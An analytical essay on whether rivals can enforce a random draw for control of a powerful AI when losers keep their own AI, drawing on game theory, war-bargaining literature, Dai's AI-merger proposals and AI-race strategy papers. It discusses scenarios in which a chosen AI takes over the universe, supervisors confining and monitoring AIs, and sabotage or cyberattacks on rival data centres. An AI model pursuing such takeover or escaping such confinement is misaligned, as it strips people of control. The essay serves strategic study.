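# Enforcing a lottery over control of an AI when the losers have powerful AI of their own

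## What is a lottery over control of an AI, and why would rivals agree to one?

A lottery over control of an AI is an agreement among rivals to let a random draw decide whose wishes a powerful AI will serve. The rivals may be people, companies, states or looser groups. Each is a principal, meaning a party on whose behalf an AI acts. Several principals may have a claim on a single AI, or each may have its own AI but expect that only one of them will end up directing what happens afterwards. In both cases they cannot agree on what the AI should do, and a draw settles the question without anyone having to persuade the others. The main alternative is a compromise that guarantees every principal a share of control or resources.

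Suppose two equally strong parties want control of an AI, and control is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight destroys 0.2 of the prize, so each can expect half of 0.8, or 0.4. That 0.4 is a party's fighting value, which is what it can expect from breaking the agreement and contesting control by force, sabotage or other means. A fair coin toss destroys nothing and is worth 0.5 to each, so both might prefer it to a fight.

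Before the coin lands, or ex ante in economists' terms, each party has an even chance of getting 1, so the lottery is worth 0.5 to each. Afterwards, or ex post, one party has 1 and the other has 0, and the loser may still be able to fight. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party does best by keeping it at every stage, including after it has lost, with no outside power to compel it. Political scientists use the term "commitment problem" for cases where a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because some side will later gain by breaking it, and the others can see this coming.

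Insurance has the same structure. A homeowner and an insurer can agree on a policy only while neither knows whether the house will burn. Once it has burnt, the insurer would be better off not paying. Insurance works because a court makes the insurer pay, but rival states have no court to make the loser of a lottery accept the result.

### Why draw lots when the parties could share?

Sharing is often better for both sides than gambling on winning everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. Both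 powers are risk-averse and care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so the essay values resources by their base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit. The gamble is then worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both powers would therefore prefer an even split, which would guarantee each of them 5,000 units.

A formal lottery for the same stakes would also be worth 100 units. Its only advantage over the race would be avoiding whatever the race destroys, while the split is worth fifty times as much to each side. Parties with these preferences should therefore share rather than hold a lottery.

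The same arithmetic shows why rivals have reason to settle early, whatever form the settlement takes. At even odds, the two powers would together accept as little as 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves 98% of the total as a gain to divide. When one side's chance of winning reaches 90%, that gain falls to about 60%, and at 99% it is under 9%. Forethought also calculates that both sides would accept an even split only while each has roughly an 8% to 92% chance of winning. Beyond that range, the leader would prefer the contest. The leader would reject a lottery with equal odds at a smaller advantage, because a side that expects a 90% chance of winning a contest that would do little damage has little reason to accept a 50% chance instead.

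So rivals need a reason to hold a lottery rather than split the prize. The clearest reason is that the prize would lose its value if they divided it.

### Paperclips and staples

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an extreme case of such a prize in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI's sole goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and another's is to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 util, a unit of satisfaction, if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 utils otherwise. At most one can succeed, because their shares can't add up to more than 100%. A destructive war could leave both with 0 utils. An even split seems fair, but it would be just as bad for them as such a war, because each would get only 50% of the universe and therefore 0 utils.

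Two months earlier, Dai (2008) had suggested a general way for AIs to cooperate in *trade or merge?*. Companies that trade with each other keep paying for bargaining and contract enforcement, and companies that merge keep paying for managers whose interests differ from the owners'. Two AIs could avoid both expenses by building a third AI, checking its design once as they build it, and handing it everything they own. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of the original AIs' utility functions, which score every possible outcome by how much an agent wants it.

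Adding utilities fails as a way to merge a paperclip AI with a staple AI. Suppose a universe-wide paperclip project would succeed with probability 0.95 and a staple project with probability 0.94. A merged AI that adds the two utilities scores 0.95 for pursuing paperclips and 0.94 for pursuing staples, so it pursues paperclips. It would make the same choice if the gap were one in a million. The staple AI gets nothing, so it will refuse to merge if it knows the odds beforehand.

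If a fair coin chooses the project, the paperclip AI can expect 0.475 and the staple AI 0.47, and both could agree to that. But the total is 0.945, slightly less than the 0.95 available from paperclips alone, so the merged AI would never toss the coin of its own accord. In general, if the two projects have success probabilities *p* and *q*, and the coin picks the first with probability *λ*, the mixture is worth *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*q*, which can never exceed the larger of *p* and *q*. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore never strictly prefers a mixture to the best option in it. The two AIs need any joint successor to have that preference, because each option on its own leaves one of them with nothing.

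Dai took this as a sign that the standard notion of rationality, which was built to describe individuals, fits badly when an AI has to represent a group. For rivals bargaining over control, a lottery is the only option both can accept, because neither will accept the other's victory and a split is useless to both.

Dai put the acceptable chance close to 50%, which makes sense for AIs of about equal strength. But a lottery can give the parties unequal chances, and a weaker party would accept less. If it had only a 30% chance of winning a war, a lottery that gave it slightly more than 30% would be an improvement, and it would accept an even lower chance if the war would be destructive.

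The same post has a second case, in which the AIs want the same thing but disagree about a fact. They find a locked safe, and each attempt at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. On its own, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from trying its guess, so it tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance, expect 1.35 utils from trying one, and keep the dollar. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. A coin flip would leave one guess untried. A compromise that lets each AI spend its own dollar is better, so a disagreement about facts does not by itself call for a lottery.

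Dai's threshold is contrived, and few people would count 59% of the universe as nothing. But real principals could still disagree over questions about a single AI that look hard to divide, such as which of two incompatible goals takes priority when they conflict, or who may order the AI to shut down. Principals who think such a question matters most are in roughly the position of the paperclip and staple AIs, even if they would happily share everything else.

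### A fixed date and a random winner

Expecting a lottery can also encourage people to bargain, even if no lottery is held. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described a method, developed with his colleague Toby Ord, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under plain majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would have no need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of adoption equalled its share of the votes, which gives even a small faction something to trade. Unknown to the delegates, the parliament always adopts the option with the most votes. In his illustration, a person who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism lives selfishly,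 except for donating some income to reducing existential risks.

Bostrom's delegates are imaginary and cannot leave, but in January 2010 Dai proposed a similar idea for a group of real people. He wanted an AI that would represent all of them. The standard method is to average their utility functions, but this requires a common scale for comparing how strongly two people want things, and no agreed scale exists. Dai instead proposed building one AI for each person, programmed with that person's utility function, and setting a future date on which one of the AIs would be chosen at random and allowed to take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate with each other, with help to enforce their agreements if they needed it. He thought the scheme was plainly fair because everyone would start with equal bargaining power.

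Dai did not expect the draw to matter much. It set the fallback, which was the outcome if talks failed. With five people, the fallback would be five possible futures, each with a one-in-five chance. Any agreement would have to be better than that gamble for everyone who signed it. If all the AIs reached an agreement, he reasoned, it would make no difference which of them the draw selected, because any winner would carry out the same plan. To counter extortion, where one AI threatens something dreadful to get better terms, he suggested that the designers could program each AI to count no outcome as worse than the fallback, so that such threats would give it no reason to concede.

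That reasoning depends heavily on the promised help with enforcement. On the appointed day one AI receives everything, and it would then serve its own values better by dropping the concessions it had made to the others. The winner therefore has to be held to any agreement made in anticipation of the draw, and the losers have to be held to the result. In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that the more powerful members of the group had worked hard for their position and would fight the scheme before it began. Dai replied that equal power was not essential and that some other distribution could replace it. This answers the complaint about how many tickets each party gets, but it leaves open what a strong party will do when its ticket loses.

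Dai could set that question aside because he assumed a supervisor. Another participant suggested confining the AIs to a safe channel for negotiation, with no physical powers and another AI monitoring them. Dai replied that he had meant something similar, in which a supervising process would govern the talks and eventually pick one AI to release into the world. The losing AIs would never be released, so they would have no factories, weapons or networks with which to dispute the result.

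Rivals who already control powerful AI have no supervisor to enforce an agreement between them. Dai raised this problem in 2008, while discussing minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. Such minds might rely on a trusted third party to verify and enforce the bargain, and he asked who would play that part once only two groups remained. Forethought makes a similar point about states. The United States and China cannot appeal to a stronger power, and sanctions or a damaged reputation will not deter a state that expects to win a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word.

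### What the losers still hold

How much a missing supervisor matters depends on what the losers have left when the draw is over.

In the mildest case, the losers can do little more than object. For example, a company's directors might disagree about the values of its one AI, draw lots, and give the winner sole authority to instruct it. The losers can complain, resign or campaign for another draw. Their fighting value is close to zero, so the result stands even if they object, and most of the difficulty is in persuading them beforehand that the draw is fair. Dai's confined AIs are also in this position.

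Losers with a key or a veto are better placed. Several principals might have to approve each major change to the shared AI, or the AI might run in a data centre on the loser's territory. Such a loser can stop the AI or slow it down but cannot make it serve anyone other than the winner. It may use this power to seek concessions that were not in the original agreement. How much it can get depends on how much a stoppage would harm each side.

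A lottery is hard to enforce when the losers have separate, powerful AIs of their own. The draw names a winner but leaves every party's chips, models and weapons in place, so each party can expect as much from a fight as it could before. In the small example, the losing party now has 0 under the agreement but could still expect 0.4 from a fight. Forethought warns that the technologies a party would need to break away from a deal could be fairly easy to build up in secret and correspondingly hard to monitor. The winner knows this and has its own reasons to strike first or keep its forces ready, and either response reduces the savings that made the lottery attractive.

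## When does a loser gain by breaking the result?

A loser gains by breaking the result whenever it can expect more from a fight than the draw left it. Political scientists came to the same problem by asking why states ever go to war.

War destroys things that both sides value, and both know this beforehand, so there should be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

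This reasoning assumes a prize that the players can split. If only one side can have it, perhaps no settlement satisfies both. Fearon accepted this as a logically possible explanation of war but doubted that it explains many real wars, because most disputes involve several issues at once and states can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere. When an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties could alternate between them or choose one at random. He noted that Mafia dons seem to have avoided internal wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts. States find such arrangements harder. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposed that nobody had thought of letting the two candidates take turns, because too many conventions stood in the way.

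### War as a costly lottery

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) took the idea of random allocation further. Suppose two states, A and B, want a territory they cannot divide. A would win a war for it with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of its value. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. In effect, it is a lottery for the territory that reduces the value of the prize.

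They could draw lots at the same odds instead of fighting. A would still get the territory with probability *p*, but nothing would be destroyed, so A's expected payoff would rise to *p* and B's to 1 − *p*. Both do better as long as war destroys anything.

The argument also covers much more complicated conflicts. If both sides have the same information, any dispute gives each side some chance of winning the prize and some expected loss. A lottery with the same chances and no losses is better for both, even if they enjoy taking risks, because it offers them the same gamble without the losses. Powell concluded that an indivisible prize cannot explain war by itself, since the parties could hold a lottery instead. He argued that they may not hold one because they may be unable to commit themselves to abide by the result, so he classed indivisibility as a commitment problem.

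He compared the situation to arbitration. Two firms with a contract dispute can save legal fees by going to an arbitrator, provided each has about the same chance of winning there as in court. But they save nothing if the losing firm can ignore the ruling or take the case to court anyway. A lottery between rivals has the same problem when no court can enforce the result. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) likewise treat a weighted coin toss as a way to allocate an indivisible prize that would work if states could credibly promise to honour it.

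### What the loser compares

Powell's calculation explains why both parties would agree to a lottery, but the loser's compliance depends on a stricter condition. A lottery is self-enforcing only if each party gets at least its fighting value under every possible result.

Let *u*ᵢ(*r*) be what party *i* receives under result *r*, and let *w*ᵢ be what it could get by fighting once the result is known. A party will want to sign if the average of *u*ᵢ(*r*) over all possible results is at least what it could get by fighting immediately. It will comply only if *u*ᵢ(*r*) ≥ *w*ᵢ for the result that comes up. A party may therefore want to sign even though some results would lead it to break the agreement, and losing is usually such a result when the winner takes everything.

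In the example of the two equal parties, both sign because the lottery is worth 0.5 to each and war is worth 0.4. Suppose A then wins the toss. B gets 0 if it accepts the result and expects 0.4 if it fights, so it fights. This leaves A with an even chance of a damaged prize, a chance worth 0.4, instead of a prize worth 1. The same happens with the names reversed if B wins. Both parties can work this out before the toss, so the lottery is worth only 0.4 to each, the same as war, and they have no reason to hold it.

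Changing the odds of the draw doesn't solve this. Better odds may persuade a stronger party to take part, but if it loses after having a 70% chance, it has just as little as a loser that had a 30% chance.

Making a fight more destructive doesn't remove the loser's incentive to break the result either. If a fight would destroy 90% of the prize, war would be worth only 0.05 to each party, and before the result was known a coin toss would be worth ten times as much. But the loser has no share of the prize to lose, so it would still get 0 by accepting the result and 0.05 by fighting.

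The prospect of losing things it already owns and would keep if it accepted defeat, such as its cities, factories or AI systems, can deter the loser. If this loss is *c*, a loser with a chance *p* of winning the fight gains by fighting when *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than *c*. In the example, the loser accepts only if it would lose goods of its own worth at least 0.4 of the prize, on top of the damage to the prize. Fearon's players each pay $20 of their own money to fight, which is too little to deter the loser. If they tossed a coin for the $100, the loser would get nothing by accepting the result and could expect $30 on average from fighting. The cost of fighting would have to reach $50 before the loser gave up.

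The harm from fighting must be even greater to deter the loser if losing is worse than getting nothing. A winner with a very powerful AI might take what the loser already has. If the loser expects to lose 0.3 of its own goods this way, accepting is worth −0.3, and a fight has to do it at least 0.7 of harm to deter it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not trample them, concedes that reassurance would be difficult if those rivals were very confident that America would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them. The paper treats uncertainty as more realistic, in which case promises of restraint might keep the rivals' fear below the level at which they would attack.

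A party may also fight without expecting to win. Spaniel and his co-authors open with the Tamil Tigers, who ran a breakaway state with its own courts and bank for more than two decades before losing Sri Lanka's civil war. In their model, each side holds some share of the disputed good while the war lasts. A side with a large wartime share and little patience may prefer a war it is sure to lose, because it keeps that share until the war ends. The model produces war only if the two sides differ in patience, since equally patient sides can always find a division they both prefer to war. A winner-takes-all draw offers the loser no such division. The loser therefore has a reason to hold out if it can keep running its own AI during the fight and gains more from doing so than it loses by fighting.

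Patience may not do much to stop losers from breaking the result either. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) show in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* that when a fight would change the rivals' later positions, those who care more about the future have more reason to fight, because winning brings benefits for a long time. Participants in their laboratory experiment behaved this way. This contradicts the common expectation that rivals who care about the future will cooperate because each has more to lose from a feud. A single draw for permanent control of a powerful AI is an extreme case, though drawing again at intervals would change the incentive to fight.

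### Losers who accepted anyway

People sometimes accept a loss even when, in theory, they would gain by rejecting it. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) paired up 198 students and offered each pair a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar, in each of 30 rounds. The pair could let a coin toss decide who won, but either player could reject the result. If that happened, both spent money to compete for the prize, and the more a player spent relative to the other, the better that player's chance of winning. In theory, each would spend 25 francs and make an expected profit of 25, so the loser of the toss should always reject the result.

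Losers accepted the result 58% of the time when the experimenters imposed the toss, 61% when each pair could choose whether to have one, and 78% when having one cost each player 5 francs. But pairs chose the toss only 26% of the time when there was a fee, compared with 71% when it was free, so the version with the fee had the most conflict overall even though its losers were the most likely to accept the result. Pairs avoided conflict in 54% of rounds with the imposed toss, 41% with the free choice and 20% with the fee. Kimbrough and his co-authors suggest that the fee kept out players who would not have honoured the result, and that each player who paid it gave the other a reason to reciprocate.

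These results are encouraging, but a losing player gave up only an expected 25 cents and would usually face the same partner again a minute or two later, with another even chance of winning. Accepting a loss may have been part of an unspoken agreement to take turns. A state that loses a single draw for control of the future has much more at stake and will not get another draw.

### When a draw enforces itself

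The loser has no reason to break the result when a fight is the worst outcome for both sides. The standard example in game theory is chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash.

Suppose each of the two equal parties would also lose 0.9 of its own goods in a fight. Fighting is then worth 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 to each. Each party can press its claim to the prize or yield. If both yield, assume each has an even chance of getting it. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

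| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| **A presses** | 1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each party wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If they can't coordinate and each chooses at random, the only stable pattern is for each to press half the time. They then fight in a quarter of cases, and each can expect 0.25. With a public coin toss, they never fight and each can expect 0.5, without any enforcement. If the coin lands heads, A presses and B yields, and tails means the reverse. On heads, B expects A to press, so it yields, because yielding gets it 0 and pressing gets it −0.5. A expects B to yield, so it presses.

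The game theorist Robert Aumann named this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. A shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. The same coin doesn't work with the original numbers, because if fighting is worth 0.4, each party does better by pressing whatever the other does, and so would ignore a recommendation to yield.

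The battle of the sexes game works in a similar way. A couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Two principals would be in this position if a shared AI needed approval from both to act, and each preferred the other's plan to no action. Suppose each gets 1 from its own plan, 0.5 from the other's and 0 from a deadlock. If a toss selects one plan, the loser gets 0.5 by approving it and 0 by vetoing it, so it approves. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would not have this reason to comply, because the staple AI gets nothing from either a universe of paperclips or a deadlock.

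Even where the draw works, it depends on what each side expects the other to do. In a game of chicken, it is just as stable for the loser of the draw to press and the winner to back down as it is for both to follow the coin. If the loser could convince the winner that it would press regardless, the winner would have to choose between backing down, with a payoff of 0, and fighting, with a payoff of −0.5. The coin settles the matter only if both sides believe that both will follow it, and only if both know that a fight would be worse for the loser than losing.

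### Odds, secrecy and overconfidence

A party's expected gain from fighting depends on its chance of winning, which powerful AI could change quickly. Much recent writing on AI and war starts from the possibility that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that rational states that believed this would see a rival's project as a threat to their existence and as grounds for espionage and military intervention. The loser of a lottery would have even clearer grounds, because it would know exactly whose AI was about to become dominant.

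If the winner's advantage arrived instantly, the result would hold, because the loser would have almost no chance of overturning it. A slower handover is more dangerous because it gives the loser time to fight. Suppose a fight would destroy 0.1 of the loser's own goods and winning would gain it 0.8. The loser expects to gain by fighting as long as its chance of winning is above 12.5%, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. An equal party starts at 50% and knows that its chances will only get worse. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power are an underlying cause of several kinds of war for this reason.

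A party that is already much stronger will refuse a fair coin toss. In the example, this happens once its chance of winning a fight passes 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. *Parity Promotes Peace* models two rivals who can agree to a coin toss before any conflict begins. In that model too, a much stronger rival prefers to fight, while roughly equal rivals agree to the toss. In the accompanying experiment, though, the option of a toss reduced conflict even between very unequal players.

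The parties act on their own estimates of their chances, and both may be too optimistic. In Fearon's example, if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Similarly, if each of two equal parties believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each values a fight at 0.64 and will refuse a coin toss worth 0.5. If they have already held the toss, the loser will fight unless it expects to lose at least 0.64 of its own goods.

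AI could make such errors more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

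Parties often don't show each other what they have, even when doing so might help them avoid this. Fearon explained why with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a better idea of how much its own army had improved. Announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare. A party with an undisclosed way of breaking into its rival's data centres would have the same problem, because the rival could fix the weakness as soon as it learned of it.

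Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who will honour a draw. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) models a country that demands payment and may be either willing to fight or bluffing. Its rival sometimes refuses to pay because it suspects a bluff, and if it is wrong, war follows. Something similar could happen with a lottery. A party that would lose 0.5 of its own goods in a fight will accept defeat, and one that would lose only 0.1 will not. Both will sign and promise to comply, because they lose nothing by signing and gain a chance of winning everything, so the winner can't tell from a signature which kind of loser it faces. Requiring parties to give something up to enter the draw might separate the two, as the 5-franc fee seems to have done in the experiment.

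Better AI might also reduce misjudgement. Rendall and his co-authors allow that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and biases that distort human decisions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AI matches human abilities, when states know little about each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disagrees there, arguing that fast competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. For a lottery, openness matters more than speed, because parties that can see each other's capabilities can at least agree on what the loser would gain by fighting.

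### Striking first

A party's chances may also depend on who attacks first. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is betrayed first dies and can't retaliate.

Powell's version gives a threshold. Suppose that attacking first raises a party's chance of winning by *f*, waiting to be attacked lowers it by *f*, and a fight destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. No peaceful division can satisfy both sides if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If *d* is 0.2, this happens when *f* is above 0.125, so that an attacker facing an equal wins more than 62.5% of the time. A fair lottery between equals breaks down at the same point, before the coin is tossed, because a surprise attack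 with a 62.5% chance of success is worth 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, as much as a lottery that everyone honours.

Smaller advantages from striking first cause harm after the toss. If *f* is 0.1, a loser that strikes first can expect 0.48, compared with 0.4 when neither side has the advantage of surprise. The winner can expect only 0.32 if it waits for that attack, but 0.48 if it attacks first. A winner that thinks the loser is likely to fight therefore has good reason to attack immediately after the toss, and the loser knows this.

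Some analysts whom Rendall and his co-authors cite worry that AI could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences that let nothing through. Such abilities would give a large advantage to the side that used them first. Fear of these abilities could be dangerous even if they prove impossible. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, writing in the Kreps volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack while it still has them.

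### Nuclear deterrence and cheap sabotage

Fearon has become one of the main sceptics about this danger. In the 2025 volume, he argues that AI will not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike or to build a perfect defence against its missiles. No state could test such a plan under realistic conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computers and other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade another nuclear power.

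If he is right, the loser of a lottery would lose far more than 0.4 in an all-out war, and a lottery between nuclear powers would look more like the game of chicken. The prize would also be smaller. A winner that cannot safely invade the loser may not be able to make it switch off its own AI, so the loser would keep a good deal of what was at stake whichever way the coin landed.

Rendall and his co-authors give further reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly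 improving itself. A party that had just lost a lottery for control of such an AI would be unlikely to dismiss its importance.

The loser also has options short of all-out war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They consider such projects relatively easy to sabotage and believe that this threat already restrains the leading powers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step in their argument for an American project and a Chinese response. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage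 or attack, and a further 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The first two steps matter most for the loser of a lottery, and they imply a 42% chance of sabotage or attack on that scale.

Delaney's estimates are personal judgements about a race, and a state that had agreed to a lottery might behave differently. His list of possible attacks is still useful because an attacker would lose far more from some than from others. It runs from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, through the assassination of researchers, to conventional and nuclear strikes. A loser will choose whichever option leaves it best off. In the chicken example, open war was worth −0.5. If a cyberattack had only a 10% chance of winning back the prize and lost the attacker 0.02 of its own goods, it would be worth 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.06. That is more than 0, so the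 loser would break the result. The threat of retaliation may not stop it, because Mueller points out that the victim of a covert attack may not be able to tell who was responsible. The main restraint is the risk that the victim responds more fiercely than the attacker expected. Delaney notes that this is a real possibility, since the same data centres may support a country's economy and its armed forces.

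A loser can gain from sabotage even if it captures nothing. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) distinguishes between going to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI and going to war to deny them to a rival. Suppose again that the loser expects a dominant winner to take 0.3 of its goods. An attack with an even chance of preventing that dominance is worth 0.15 to the loser, so the loser gains by attacking if it expects to lose less than 0.15 in doing so, even if the attack wrecks the AI for everyone. The winner therefore has to worry even about losers that have no hope of taking control themselves.

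## What happens when the loser demands new terms?

A loser that expects to gain 0.4 by fighting can often get that much by threatening to attack unless the winner gives it a share. The winner has good reason to agree, because a fight would destroy 0.2 of the prize.

Suppose A has won the toss between two equal parties. B will accept any share of 0.4 or more. A also expects 0.4 from a fight, so it would give up as much as 0.6 to avoid one. B's share will therefore be between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on how they bargain. In Powell's basic model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If A makes it, A offers 0.4 and keeps 0.6. Powell shows that a party in A's position does better by offering the least the other side will accept than by fighting, however large that is, because it keeps whatever the fight would have destroyed. If B makes the offer, it can demand 0.6 and end up with more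 than A, even though A won the toss.

So each party gets at least 0.4 whichever way the coin lands, and the toss can affect only how they divide the 0.2 that they save by not fighting. If each party bargains as well after losing as after winning, the toss doesn't affect even that, and both get 0.5.

A threat can still end in a fight if the winner misjudges the loser. Powell points out that the loser is more likely to accept a larger offer, but a larger offer leaves the winner with less. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is its equal and a 25% chance that B has hidden strengths and would win 70% of the time. The stronger B would hold out for 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If A offers 0.56, B accepts in either case and A keeps 0.44. If A offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when B is its equal, but gets a fight worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to it when B is stronger. The low offer is worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.24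 = 0.51 to A on average, which is more than 0.44, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 25% risk of war.

### Writing the loser's share into the agreement

If both parties expect the loser to extract 0.4, they can agree before the draw on a floor, a minimum share that each party gets whatever the result of the draw. With a floor of 0.4 each, only 0.2 is left to draw for. The winner gets 0.6 and the loser 0.4, the same split as if A had won the toss, heard B's threat and made its best offer. The lottery is still worth 0.5 to each party beforehand, and it now meets the ex post condition, because the loser can't expect more from a fight than its floor. The floor doesn't help if B is secretly stronger, because B would still gain by rejecting 0.4 to fight for 0.56.

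Unequal parties can draw lots for no more of the prize than equal ones can. If A would win a fight 70% of the time and the fight would destroy 20% of the prize, the floors are 0.56 for A and 0.24 for B, which again leaves 0.2. In general, if A would win with probability *p* and a fight would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, the floors are *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). They add up to 1 − *d*, so the parties can draw lots only for the remaining *d*.

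The parties can put more at stake in the lottery if losing it also makes a party weaker. Suppose the loser would have only a 10% chance of winning a fight. The floor falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and guaranteeing each party that much leaves 0.84 for the lottery to allocate. The winner gets 0.92 and the loser 0.08. Anything the parties do in advance to reduce the loser's chance of winning a fight therefore increases the share a lottery can allocate.

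A winner that has become stronger can also demand new terms. Suppose the parties agreed on floors of 0.4, and control of the AI then raises the winner's chance in a fight to 90%. A fight is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the winner, which has only 0.6 under the agreement. It can therefore force the loser's share down to 0.28, and perhaps as far as 0.08. If the loser's chance of winning a fight is *q*, neither side gains by fighting as long as the loser's share is between *q*(1 − *d*) and *q*(1 − *d*) + *d*. This range is 0.4 to 0.6 for equal parties and 0.08 to 0.28 for a loser with a 10% chance. The ranges don't overlap, so a floor that both sides accept at the time of the draw may fail once the winner has become stronger.

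A loser that expects its position to weaken should therefore ask for its share immediately. *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (2026) has a similar result for commercial contracts in which one party owes some money now and some later, and may escape the later payment by renegotiating. The best contract requires a larger payment at the start when escape is more likely, and the whole payment at the start when escape is certain.

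Giving the loser its share early is risky because the loser may use it to fight, as it could with chips or data centres. Powell's historical example is Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938, when the territory at stake also affected the balance of power. In his model, if one side's chance of winning a fight is about to rise by Δ, a patient rival prefers to fight at once when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If *d* is 0.2, this means any Δ above 0.25. A lottery winner facing an equally strong loser would therefore rather fight than hand over computing power that raised the loser's chance from 50% to above 75%. Money, or a guaranteed supply of medicines that the AI develops, would be safer to hand over.

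A floor also requires something the parties can divide. Dai's staple AI has no use for 40% of the universe. If it lost a draw but still had a 40% chance of winning a fight, it could demand a second draw with at least that chance of winning. The loser of the second draw could make the same demand, so further draws would settle nothing as long as every loser could still fight. The parties would have to find something else to give the loser that it values.

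### A sale and a second toss

The loser may ask for new terms without making a threat, because the winner may control something that the loser values more. Suppose a tenth of the AI's computing time is worth 0.05 to A, the winner, and 0.1 to B, the loser, and B offers goods worth 0.07 to either of them. A gains 0.02 by selling and B gains 0.03 by buying, so they would make this trade even if B had no weapons.

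The loser can also appeal to fairness and ask for another draw. The standard example comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She thinks tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving the treat to either child, and both children agree to the toss. Abigail wins. Benjamin protests that it is unfair for only his sister to get a treat. He has a seemingly good argument for a second toss, because his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and she is now about to give Abigail the treat. If Abigail wins again, he can repeat the argument.

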